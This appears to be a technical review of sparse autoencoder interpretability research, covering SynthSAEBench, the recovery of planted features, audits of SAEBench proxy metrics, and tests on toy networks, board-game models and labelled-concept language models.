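Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best but reconstructed the data worse than every architecture except standard L1. Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction and the worst F1. Its uniqueness of 0.83 means that about 700 of its 4,096 latents matched a feature that another latent already matched.

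Matryoshka's lead over BatchTopK depends on the L0. Its F1 is 0.15 higher at an L0 of 25, but only 0.04 higher at 20. With each architecture at its better setting, Matryoshka scores 0.88 and BatchTopK 0.82. BatchTopK does better below the true L0, which the developers attribute to absorption, since it lets an SAE represent the same features with fewer active latents. For every architecture, a higher L0 raised recall and lowered precision.

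Matryoshka's design suits hierarchical data. Its smaller subsets of latents have to reconstruct the input by themselves, so a latent for a general feature can't rely on more specific latents outside its subset. In this benchmark, the smallest subset also has 128 latents, the same as the number of roots. Matryoshka still had the best recovery in a variant with deeper trees, but that variant also had 128 roots. A test with a different number of roots would show whether the match helps Matryoshka.

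To find out how much information the data contain, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe on the true labels for each of the 4,096 most frequent features. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, so most of the information is available to a simple linear detector, but the SAEs failed to extract it. The two averages are not fully comparable, because the probes had individually tuned thresholds and their average covers a fixed set of features, while the SAE average covers whichever features the SAE's latents resemble.

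SAEs can score higher than the probes. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* (2026) describes how one of the benchmark's developers used Claude, an AI model from Anthropic, to improve SAEs on this test. Claude's design raised F1 from 0.88 to 0.97 but MCC only from 0.78 to 0.84. Agents run by a reader reached an F1 of 0.989 by switching off active latents that contributed little to the reconstruction.

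The developer also gave a decoder with 4,096 directions the true activations, so that it only had to learn the directions. It reached an MCC of about 0.87. Since the activations were perfect, the remaining error must come from fitting the directions to minimise squared error. This agrees with the two-feature example, where hedging tilts the latent's direction but the latent still detects its feature perfectly.

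### How Matching Pursuit gains from superposition

An ordinary SAE selects all its active latents at once, whereas a Matching Pursuit SAE selects them one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before selecting the next, as in the earlier search through random directions.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso lowered the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256 while keeping 16,384 features, which made the features overlap more. Explained variance fell for every architecture except Matching Pursuit, whose explained variance rose while its MCC and F1 fell.

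The calculation for that search suggests why. With 4,096 random directions in D dimensions, each selection removes about 12/D of the remaining energy, which is 0.8% in 1,536 dimensions, 1.6% in 768 and 4.8% in 256. Each selection therefore removes more when there are fewer dimensions, even if the chosen latent is unrelated to the features present. This effect accumulates over 25 selections, and training can increase it by adapting the directions.

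For an ordinary encoder, overlap mainly causes errors, because every active feature slightly changes the encoder's reading of the others and nothing corrects the resulting activations. Matching Pursuit selects each latent based on the residual from earlier selections, so it can compensate for a poor choice by adding another latent that happens to fit.

Matching Pursuit's explained variance on the standard benchmark also seems too high for clean recovery. The 4,096 most frequent features make up about three quarters of the active features on an average input. Strengths vary little between features, so an SAE that recovered those 4,096 perfectly would explain roughly three quarters of the variance. Matching Pursuit explained 84%, and the excess must come from latents that also reconstruct parts of other features.

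Claude's best design strengthened the encoder with a milder form of the same idea. After the first encoding, it calculated the remaining error and corrected the latent activations once. According to the developer's account, more than three rounds of correction seemed to raise explained variance but made the latents track the planted features less well.

### Is the benchmark a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a "controlled lower-bound test". SAEs assume that features are directions whose contributions add up, and the benchmark's data is built to satisfy that assumption. They argue that an architecture that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on a real network, where the assumption may be false.

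The argument is sound if the benchmark is at least as easy as a real network in every way that matters. Its exactly linear features and simple dependencies make it easier, but other choices could make it harder. Its feature directions are random, whereas a trained network might arrange features that often occur together so that they interfere less with each other. The hierarchy covers all of the 4,096 most frequent features, and nobody knows whether language models are that hierarchical. The researchers acknowledge that they don't know the right number of features or the right levels of correlation, hierarchy and superposition.

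SynthSAEBench uses an amount of overlap between features chosen to resemble that of a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The comparison is based on each feature's overlap with its closest neighbour. The interference in an actual input also depends on how many features are active at once, and nobody knows that number for a language model.

Rankings can also change with the settings. In variants with different correlations, frequencies and hierarchies, Matryoshka SAEs generally stayed ahead on recovery. But when feature strengths varied widely, standard L1 SAEs had the highest MCC, although they had the lowest in the main test. An architecture could therefore do poorly on the standard benchmark and still suit a network whose features vary widely in strength.

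Poor tuning can also make an architecture look like a failure. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) cite a test with 128 planted features in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them with 20 active latents but only 23.4% with 50. Another method's recovery fell from 100% to 3.9% when its assumptions about feature frequencies were wrong. An architecture should be tested across a fair range of settings before anyone concludes it has failed.

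The benchmark is therefore a sensible screening test, and a bad result is a reason for doubt, but it is not a strict lower bound. SynthSAEBench also argues more narrowly that nonlinear features can't be the only reason SAEs have problems on language models. The benchmark does support this claim, because SAEs have trouble with hierarchy, correlation and superposition even when its features are perfectly linear.

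### Do results transfer to language models?

The researchers also argue that results on SynthSAEBench transfer to language models, because it reproduces five known findings:

- Matryoshka SAEs do well on quality scores despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstruct well but do poorly on quality scores.
- SAEs detect concepts less accurately than supervised probes.
- Raising L0 increases recall and reduces precision.
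- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.

Some of these results would probably hold on almost any dataset. Probes, unlike SAEs, learn from labels, so their advantage is unsurprising. Allowing more latents to be active naturally produces more true positives and more false positives. BatchTopK and JumpReLU are closely related, since a BatchTopK SAE becomes a JumpReLU SAE with a single shared threshold after training. The two also had similar recovery in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, although both recovered few features there.

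The findings on Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit are better evidence, because ranking the two by reconstruction alone would put them in the opposite order. But the researchers knew both results beforehand, and they included the hierarchy because SAEs were known to struggle with it. On the independent features of *Sanity Checks*, Matryoshka did no better than TopK, so its advantage depends on the kind of data.

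A stronger test would be to find an improvement on the benchmark first and then check whether it holds in language models. Claude's changes made this test possible, but the results so far are inconclusive. The correction step seemed to break SAEs on language models at the strength that worked best on the benchmark. At lower strengths, its effect was too small to distinguish from noise in the language-model scores. The developer also suspected that Claude had over-optimised for this one dataset and planned to test the changes on a set of datasets with different properties.

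So there is some evidence that broad differences between architectures carry over, but not yet that small improvements do. A failure to transfer would not contradict the lower-bound argument, which applies only to methods that fail on the benchmark.

### The objection about width

An SAE with 4,096 latents can't give each of 16,384 features its own latent, so one could object that the benchmark mostly measures the shortage of latents. In the small experiments on hedging, correlated features caused no trouble when the SAE had enough latents.

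Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reply that SAEs for language models are also too narrow to learn every feature. They view imperfect recovery "not as a confound but as the target problem", and want architectures that learn clean features despite that limit. Chanin's reference SAE shows that a perfect MCC is possible at this width.

Real SAEs also show evidence of hedging. Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, continued training, and measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones, compared with movement along random directions. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder directions should lose part of what the new latents now represent. The effect was largest in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer and much smaller in wider ones, but it remained at 65,536.

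The reply justifies testing narrow SAEs, but testing only one width makes it hard to tell why recovery fails. The decoder trained on true activations allows a rough estimate. Its MCC was 0.13 short of perfect, while Matryoshka's, at 0.79, was 0.21 short. This suggests that more than half of Matryoshka's shortfall comes from fitting too few directions to the data, and the rest from errors in its activations. Training the same architectures with 16,384 latents would test this more directly. Hedging should mostly disappear, while absorption should remain or get worse.

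### Why recovery was much lower on other data

BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered under 10% of the features in the long-tailed data of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, but had an MCC of about 0.75 on SynthSAEBench. These results differ partly because they use different scores. The recovery rate counts only features above a similarity threshold of 0.8, while MCC is an average, which can reach 0.75 even if most pairs are below 0.8. As a share of all features, recovery on SynthSAEBench could not exceed about 25% unless single latents matched several features.

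The data also differ in several ways:

| | SynthSAEBench | *Sanity Checks*, long-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 16,384 | 3,200 |
| Dimensions | 768 | 100 |
| Latents | 4,096 | 3,200 |
| Active features per input | 34 | 20 |
| Rarest features | About 500 per million inputs | About 3 per million inputs |
| Dependence between features | Trees and weak correlations | None |

Dependence between features can't explain the lower recovery in *Sanity Checks*, because SynthSAEBench has more dependence. A shortage of latents can't explain it either, because the SAEs in *Sanity Checks* had one latent for every feature.

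Rarity probably explains part of the difference in recovery. About half of the features in the long-tailed data are rarer than the rarest in SynthSAEBench. In 200 million samples, a feature that occurs 3 times per million would appear about 600 times, while one that occurs 500 times per million (0.05%) would appear about 100,000 times. But rarity is not the whole explanation, because BatchTopK and JumpReLU recovered almost nothing even when every feature in *Sanity Checks* was equally common.

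Crowding is more likely to be the main cause. In *Sanity Checks*, interference has a standard deviation of about 0.45, so about 40 inactive features per input score higher than a typical active one, even when the encoder uses the true directions. The same calculation for SynthSAEBench gives a standard deviation of √(34/768) ≈ 0.21, which is low enough that this almost never happens.

TopK still recovered nearly all the equal-frequency features, so crowding may matter mainly because it makes training more sensitive to how an architecture selects its latents. The two teams also trained their SAEs differently, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned some training settings for their own data. Their toolkit lets users set the number of dimensions, the frequencies and the hierarchy separately, so changing one at a time could show how much each contributes.

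## Using planted features to audit the scores used on language models

Researchers can also use SynthSAEBench to test proxy metrics, the scores used in place of recovery to judge SAEs on language models. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025) combined eight evaluations into what is now the standard test suite and applied it to more than 200 SAEs. But on a language model, nobody can check whether the SAE with the better score has recovered more features.

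In May 2026, Chanin ran that check on planted features, where an evaluator can calculate both the proxy metric and the true recovery of every SAE. A good proxy should rank the SAEs in roughly the same order as true recovery does.

### Three proxy metrics

Sparse probing tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from only k latents. Korznikov and colleagues also used this test on their frozen SAEs. SAEBench reports the classifier's accuracy for k = 1, 2 and 5. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and tunes each classifier more carefully.

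The other two metrics delete latents and measure the effect. They come from Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) works as follows:

1. Take a set of short biographies, keep only male professors and female nurses, and train a linear classifier to tell the two professions apart. Gender and profession always coincide in these examples, so the classifier learns to use both.
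2. Train a second classifier to detect gender, and find the N latents that contribute most to it. The contribution of latent j is (dⱼ · P) × (average activation for one gender − average for the other), where dⱼ is its decoder direction and P is the classifier's weight vector.
3. Set those latents to zero and test the first classifier on biographies with every combination of gender and profession.

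The score is the share of the possible improvement that the deletion achieves:

SCR = (accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before)

If deletion raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80 and an unbiased classifier reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.5.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) needs no biased data. It trains one classifier for each of several professions, then deletes the N latents that contribute most to one of them. The score is the drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others. If deleting the "dentist" latents costs the dentist classifier 20 percentage points and the others 3 points on average, TPP is 0.17. (The formula printed in both papers has the opposite sign, which would make good SAEs score below zero, but the reported scores follow the description here.)

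Both metrics depend on N. SAEBench tries values from 5 to 500 and mainly reports results for N = 20, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting. The 2024 paper calls the choice of N an open problem, because nobody knows how many latents a good SAE should use for one concept.

### Rebuilding the tests

Chanin's synthetic SAEs had 4,096 latents, so he treated the 4,096 most frequent planted features as inside the dictionary and the other 12,288 as outside it. Each metric then got a synthetic version:

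- **Sparse probing** became 92 yes-or-no questions, such as whether feature 1,347 is active. Some questions join two or three features with "and" or "or", because a human concept may not correspond to a single feature. "The letter L", for example, might be one feature for the capital and another for the lower case. Mixed questions join features inside the dictionary with features outside it.
- **TPP** used 60 groups of four sibling features in place of professions. Siblings never occur together in this data, so each input belongs to at most one class.
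- **SCR** used pairs of features from different trees. The biased classifier saw only inputs with both features or neither, and the test deleted the latents associated with one of them. There were only 9 to 12 such tasks in each of three runs.

The questions and sibling groups outside the dictionary are negative controls. If an SAE has no latent for a feature, its score on that feature should not rise when it recovers other features better. SCR has no such control, because features outside the dictionary occur together too rarely.

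The panel included 35 trained SAEs, covering the five architectures that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had compared, each at seven L0 values from 15 to 45. Chanin added three damaged SAEs. Two had random weights, one of them with its threshold set to give a normal L0, and the third was a trained SAE with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. Chanin also added the perfect reference SAE described earlier, which any valid metric should rank at or near the top.

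### The rank correlations

A rank correlation is 1 if two scores put the SAEs in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Chanin calculated each score's rank correlation with decoder MCC, which measures directions, and with F1, which measures whether latents are active on the right inputs. The three numbers in each cell below are for 1, 4 and 16 latents for sparse probing, and for 10, 100 and 500 latents for the other two scores. The correlations cover only the 35 trained SAEs.

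| Test | Correlation with decoder MCC | Correlation with F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features inside | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 | 0.31, 0.46, −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, mixed questions | 0.55, 0.65, 0.82 | 0.52, 0.45, 0.46 |
| Sparse probing, single features outside | 0.01, 0.23, 0.19 | −0.35, −0.58, −0.37 |
| TPP, inside | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 | −0.69, −0.57, −0.49 |
| TPP, outside | 0.42, 0.75, 0.71 | −0.03, 0.36, 0.25 |
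| SCR, inside | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 | 0.41, −0.34, −0.42 |

If the 35 SAEs were independent, a correlation beyond about ±0.33 would occur by chance one time in 20. They come from only five architectures, so somewhat larger correlations could also be due to chance.

Sparse probing did best. It tracked decoder MCC on features inside the dictionary but mostly not on features outside it. This is a little surprising, since sparse probing never uses the decoder. Presumably trained SAEs with good decoder directions also tend to have good encoders.

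The test's main weakness is that it stops distinguishing between SAEs long before recovery is perfect. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE scored above 99% accuracy on the single-feature questions, although decoder MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. A classifier with 16 latents doesn't need a clean latent for the feature because it can combine several impure ones into an accurate detector. Using fewer latents makes the test harder but lowers the correlation on mixed questions. The correlation of 0.82 was measured with 16 latents, more than SAEBench's standard version uses.

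At its standard setting, TPP did not correlate with decoder MCC and had a strong negative correlation with F1, so the SAEs that detected features best tended to score worst. TPP also correlated better with decoder MCC on features outside the dictionary than on those inside. Chanin suspects TPP responds to some kind of mixing between the two sets of features.

At N = 10, SCR ranked the oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, even though its correlation of 0.65 looks acceptable. The correlation fell to −0.31 at N = 50 and −0.64 at N = 500.

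A likely reason is that SCR deletes the same number of latents from every SAE. The oracle keeps each feature in one latent, and the unwanted attribute in these tasks is one feature or a choice of two. One or two deletions should therefore remove most of the attribute, and further deletions increasingly remove latents that the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the attribute over many latents can still improve its score through deletions that lower the oracle's. If so, the problem is that N is fixed in advance, and a version of SCR that stopped deleting once the attribute was gone might do better.

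Karvonen and colleagues had already warned in SAEBench that the ranking of architectures changes at N = 500, so the −0.64 comes from a setting they did not recommend. But they considered the ranking consistent from N = 5 to N = 50, and Chanin found a negative correlation at N = 50.

### Noise on a real language model

A metric can track recovery on average and still be too noisy to compare two SAEs. To measure the noise, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on one published SAE for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed, so all the variation came from the metric.

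| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

The last column shows how far apart the scores of two SAEs, each scored once, must be to conclude at the usual 95% level that the SAEs differ. This gap is the standard deviation multiplied by √2, because both scores are noisy, and by 2.78, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the noise, for a total factor of 3.93. For TPP with 10 latents, the required gap is larger than the score.

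SCR with 10 latents is no noisier than ordinary sparse probing with one latent. Noise is therefore a good reason for avoiding TPP and preferring sae-probes, but not for choosing ordinary sparse probing over SCR.

Scores also vary with the random seed used in training. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed in one setting, using three seeds for each. Only seven of 34 scores showed clear differences between the versions: four measures from the core reconstruction tests, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and the main score from RAVEL, the test that edits facts such as which country Paris is in. With SCR at N = 10, a different version scored best for each seed. That would happen 38% of the time if the winners were random, so it illustrates the problem more than it provides separate evidence for it.

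### Scores that fall during training

Chanin also followed four SAEs through 1.5 billion tokens of training on Gemma-2-2B. Sparse probing scores improved for all four. At N = 50 and above, both TPP and SCR declined for every SAE. At N = 10, TPP improved, but SCR declined for both BatchTopK SAEs, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

This seems to contradict the 2024 paper, in which Karvonen and colleagues deleted up to 50 latents and offered rising scores during training as evidence that SCR and TPP work. But on average their SAEs reached 85% of their final SCR score within the first 20 million tokens, while Chanin's trends leave out the first 100 million, so both scores could rise quickly at first and then slowly decline. The two papers also used different layers of the model.

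The decline at N = 500 shows only that the score can rank a partly trained SAE above a fully trained one. Chanin says it implies that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one, but that goes too far because the trends don't include the untrained SAE.

Even this counts against the metrics only if the SAEs really keep improving. Their reconstruction improves, but that is weak evidence of recovery. An experimenter could use planted features to settle the question by saving checkpoints while training on SynthSAEBench and checking whether decoder MCC rises while SCR and TPP fall.

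In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained separate SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, SCR fluctuated with no clear trend as the number of tokens increased, and TPP hardly changed. But the share of latents in a BatchTopK SAE that closely matched the 500-million-token version rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. So the latents changed a great deal with little effect on TPP. Sparse probing with one latent was also roughly flat, so this result gives no reason to prefer it. Agreement with another SAE is also an imperfect sign of recovery.

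### How far the synthetic and real evidence agree

The two kinds of evidence agree best on sparse probing and on SCR at large N, and least on TPP:

| Metric | On planted features | During training on Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | Tracks decoder MCC | Rises |
| SCR, N = 10 | Tracks decoder MCC, but underrates the oracle | Falls for two of four SAEs |
| SCR, N = 50 or more | Tends to reverse the ranking by MCC | Falls |
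| TPP, N = 10 | Unrelated to decoder MCC | Rises |
| TPP, N = 100 or more | Tracks decoder MCC, but reverses F1 | Falls |

Increasing N makes TPP look better on planted features, at least by decoder MCC, but worse on Gemma. Both experiments give reasons to distrust TPP, but the reasons differ, so the results support each other less than the shared conclusion to avoid TPP suggests.

One result from the damaged SAEs favours SCR and TPP. Chanin rebuilt two of these SAEs from a Gemma SAE and ran a reduced version of the tests. Shuffling the decoder directions lowered SCR from 0.208 to −0.002 and TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, although the TPP scores were very noisy. Sparse probing stayed at 0.86 and the interpretability score at 0.79, because neither uses the decoder. Anyone who relies on sparse probing alone could therefore miss a completely wrong set of decoder directions. RAVEL also detects the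 damage, falling from 0.70 to 0.29, and is much less noisy than TPP.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues had already found that SAEs trained on a randomly initialised language model scored higher on TPP than SAEs trained on the finished model, which is a warning about the metric. But they caution that the classifiers on the random model were less accurate to begin with, which makes the two scores hard to compare.

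Using SynthSAEBench for this audit is also somewhat circular. Part of the case for its realism is that Matryoshka SAEs do well on it, as they do on the quality scores for language models. In SAEBench, those scores include SCR and TPP, the two that Chanin now rejects. Matryoshka SAEs also led on sparse probing and RAVEL, so the case for realism still has some support, but less than before.

A newer method gives some independent support, though it is only one case. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) introduces BeFOND, an SAE that revises its latent activations over several steps so that latents with overlapping directions compete. BeFOND had the highest decoder MCC on SynthSAEBench, and its lead carried over to the more reliable proxies on Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 latents, it scored 0.789 on one-latent probing over 113 tasks, compared with 0.774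 for the Matryoshka SAE, and 0.827 on RAVEL, compared with 0.748 for BatchTopK. Both gaps are well above Chanin's noise thresholds, which are about 0.004 for each metric.

*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (Gupte, Cai and colleagues, 2026) still uses SCR and TPP, but as supplements to sparse probing.

### What the audit can't establish

Planted features can't test every proxy metric. The interpretability score needs text that a language model can describe, and RAVEL needs a model whose answers can change. Chanin's evidence on these two metrics covers only noise and training, so a score that is reliable but irrelevant could pass both checks.

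The definition of success is also generous. Chanin accepts a proxy if it tracks either decoder MCC or F1, because they measure different aspects of quality. But the two often disagree. As L0 rises, F1 falls for four of the five architectures, while decoder MCC rises slightly or levels off. A proxy that simply rises with L0 could therefore track decoder MCC without measuring recovery. Sparse probing may be such a proxy, since it does not penalise latents for being active too often. Comparing only SAEs with the same L0 would rule out this explanation.

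By the same rule, TPP at N = 500 could pass on features inside the dictionary, where its correlation is 0.60 with decoder MCC, though −0.49 with F1. The negative control and the decline on Gemma count against it there.

Results also change with the generator. Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of SynthSAEBench, and these are the correlations with decoder MCC among trained SAEs:

| Planted data | SCR, N = 10 | Sparse probing, 16 latents, single features inside |
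|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Strengths vary 2.5 times as much | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Features half as frequent | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| Features 1.5 times as frequent | −0.10 | 1.00 |

Chanin takes the change in SCR from 0.90 to −0.10 as a sign that the metric is unreliable, and argues that the change is too large to be noise from the choice of tasks. But each variant had only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks. With five SAEs, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.90, and a change as large as SCR's could easily come from the choice of SAEs.

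Sparse probing varies just as widely, from 1.00 to 0.00. Chanin attributes the 0.00 to the way decoder MCC rises and falls with L0 in that variant. That may be right, but SCR should get the same benefit of the doubt, so the variants give little reason to prefer one metric to the other. The better evidence against SCR is how it scores the oracle and its negative correlations across the full panel of 35.

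## Trained networks whose structure is partly known

Between synthetic vectors and ordinary language models, researchers have built tests on trained networks for which they know part of the answer:

| Test | What the experimenter knows | What the experimenter assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Toy network that compresses planted features | The input features and the weights that store them | Larger networks store features in a similar way |
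| Language model trained on chess or Othello | The position on the board | The network stores the position square by square |
| Transformer trained to follow a program | Which components carry out which step | No other component contributes |
| Language model reading labelled sentences | The concepts in each sentence | Each concept has its own direction |

### A network that can drop a planted feature

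The toy network of Elhage and colleagues compresses a vector x of planted activations to a shorter vector h = Wx, then rebuilds it as ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the sum of the features' squared errors, each multiplied by a number called the feature's importance. An SAE tested on this network would receive h as input.

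The experimenter plants the features in x, but training determines which of them h represents. A feature can have its own dimension, share dimensions with others in superposition, or be left out. The length of Wᵢ is close to 1 if the network represents feature i and close to 0 if it doesn't.

The smallest case, two features in one dimension, is simple enough to work out by hand. Each feature is active with probability p, at a random strength between 0 and 1. Feature 1 has importance 1, and feature 2 has a lower or equal importance I. The network has two sensible options:

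- **Drop feature 2** and always guess its average. The error is I times the feature's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4).
- **Give the features opposite directions**, +1 and −1. The network then rebuilds either feature exactly when it occurs alone. When both are active, each estimate is too low by the smaller of the two activations, whose mean square is 1/6. The error is p²(1 + I)/6.

Comparing the two errors shows when keeping feature 2 is worthwhile:

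| Importance of feature 2 | Keeping it is better if each feature is active on fewer than |
|---|---|
| 1 | 57% of inputs |
| 0.5 | 44% of inputs |
| 0.1 | 16% of inputs |

Trained weights can do slightly better than exactly +1 and −1, so these limits are approximate.

An evaluator who counts every planted feature would therefore blame the interpretability method for features that the network dropped. In one of the experiments, a network with 20 features and five dimensions kept only the five most important when the features were always active. Even a perfect method would find only 5 of the 20. A fairer test counts only features whose Wᵢ has substantial length, and compares the latents with the directions of those Wᵢ.

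### Board games

The features of a larger network can't be looked up in a single matrix. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) instead used small language models trained on lists of chess or Othello moves. Their input never includes the board, but the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it must represent the position somehow.

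The team wrote down properties of the position, such as "there is a knight on f3". Twelve kinds of piece on 64 squares give 768 such properties in chess, and two colours of disc give 128 in Othello. They trained more than 500 SAEs for each game and scored them in two ways:

- **Coverage** treats each latent as a detector. For every property, it takes the highest F1 score of any latent, then averages over properties.
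- **Board reconstruction** first finds, in 1,000 games, the latents that indicate a property with a precision of at least 0.95. In another 1,000 games, it predicts that property whenever any of those latents is active, and calculates F1 for the whole board.

These are the best results for each game:

| | Chess: coverage / reconstruction | Othello: coverage / reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 / 0.01 | 0.27 / 0.08 |
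| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.95 |
| Linear probes trained on the labels | 0.98 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

The probes show that a linear detector can read the position from the network, so the network hasn't dropped the missing information. The random-weight baseline also scores far below the trained network, unlike in the studies that found similar interpretability scores for trained and random transformers.

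The two scores differ so much because splitting can lower coverage without lowering reconstruction. Suppose ten latents each detect a different tenth of the positions with a knight on f3, and never make a false detection. Each has a recall of 0.1 and an F1 of 0.18, so coverage is 0.18. Together they detect every such knight, so reconstruction is perfect. An SAE would get a coverage of 0.48 if the best latent for every property had perfect precision but detected only about a third of the cases.

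Neither score penalises surplus latents, and coverage takes a maximum over all of them. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 latents scored higher than SAEs with 4,096, although the two sizes did equally well on older measures. Some of that gain could come from having more candidates to choose from. A random-weight baseline at each width would show how much.

The properties also have to be the ones the network uses. Most interpretable latents tracked pieces relative to the player about to move, such as "my king" instead of "the white king". With activations from both players' turns, a perfect latent for "my knight on f3" would have looked like a poor detector of a white knight on f3. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using only activations from just before White's moves, but it could also arise with any concept that the researchers did not think to list.

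### Circuits trained into a network

Some interpretability methods try to find circuits, the parts of a network that together perform a task. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark for these methods, made up of 86 small transformers trained to follow known algorithms. Most of the algorithms are short programs, and the researchers assigned each step to particular components, such as one attention head.

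To make a head carry out its step of the program, Gupta and colleagues ran the network on one input but replaced that head's activation with its activation on another input. They then trained the network to give the output that the program would give after the same swap. An earlier version of this training did not constrain the other components, and some of them still influenced the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore swapped the other components' activations too and penalised any change in the output.

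Scoring is simpler than for SAEs because the components have fixed names and need no matching. A circuit-finding method ranks the connections between components, called edges, by how likely they are to belong to the circuit. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge outside it, so a random ranking scores 0.5 on average.

The experimenters compared five methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, was clearly better than subnetwork probing, a method that learns which components it can remove (p ≈ 0.0004). An earlier comparison on circuits found by hand did not show which of the two was better. ACDC did not differ significantly from an attribution method that averages gradients along a path between two inputs, while the plain gradient version of that method did poorly.

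However, the gradients in these networks were unusually small, possibly because training continued until every swap gave the right output. That could put gradient methods at a disadvantage they would not have on ordinary networks. Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis because a method that fails on such small networks is unlikely to work on large ones. This argument, like the similar one for SynthSAEBench, holds only if the test adds no difficulty of its own.

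The ground truth isn't perfect either. Setting components outside the circuit to zero changed the output, even though swapping their activations did not. These components may add a constant that the rest of the network relies on, which zeroing removes but swapping preserves. The experimenters acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable.

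They didn't test SAEs, because a network that performs one small task has too few features to need superposition. The training also fixes only which head or layer performs each step, so the directions inside that component remain unknown.

### Known concepts in ordinary language models

More recent work uses labelled text with real language models. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar that fixes four concepts in each: voice, tense, sentiment and domain. Voice and tense have two values each, sentiment has three and domain has four, for a total of 11. They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations these sentences produced in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. They could also control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together.

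Their version of MCC matches each value to the latent that correlates best with it, so one latent can match several values. Supervised probes scored higher on this measure than every SAE until the correlation between the two chosen values reached about 0.9. A TopK SAE and an SAE trained on the differences between pairs of activations came closest to the probes.

The main shortfall on DCI was low completeness, meaning that each concept was spread over many latents, even though disentanglement was high and most latents related to a single concept. Probe accuracy generally kept improving until the probe used about ten latents. The same kind of splitting lowers coverage in the board games.

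By these scores, a latent for positive sentiment should be a clean handle on sentiment. The team tested this by steering. They took the best-correlated latent for each value, set it to five times its highest normal activation, and used probes at the model's last layer to measure all 11 values. Selectivity is the change in the intended value divided by the sum of the changes in the values of other concepts, ignoring sign. These are the averages when the concepts were only weakly correlated in training:

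| SAE | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences | 0.29 | 0.37 |

Each sum covers seven to nine other values, so a selectivity of 0.25 means that a typical unintended change was about half as large as the intended one, and a selectivity of 0.84 means it was about 15% as large. Steering usually moved the right concept but often moved several others too.

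Mueller and colleagues also steered two latents at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects (R² of at least 0.98), so interactions between latents don't explain the unwanted changes.

### Does a matching direction have a causal role?

The steering results show that a latent can match a concept well without having a selective effect, but they don't show that the latents are wrong. If a model has learned that scientific writing often uses the passive voice, steering even a perfect latent for science should make the passive more likely, because later layers use the feature to predict the passive. Steering a latent far beyond its normal range can also cause effects that never occur in ordinary use.

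How an experimenter selects latents also affects what causal role the selected latents have. Mueller and colleagues cite earlier work which found that most latents that detect a concept in the input do not control it in the output. They therefore also tried selecting latents by their estimated effect on the output.

A network with planted features removes some of this uncertainty. In a small experiment from July 2026, a forum user rebuilt the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, trained L1 and TopK SAEs on it with three seeds per setting, and intervened on the latent matched to each well-represented feature. Cosine similarity correlated at 0.657 with how specific the latent's effect was. In a deliberately weak SAE, 17 of 22 matched latents, including one with a cosine of 0.92, were never active when their feature occurred alone. In the best SAE, this was true of 2 of 22.

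The 17 failures come from a setting chosen to be poor, and 2 of 22 is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 29%. The failure is also simpler than the word "causal" suggests, because a latent that is never active can't affect anything, and comparing activations would reveal this without any intervention.

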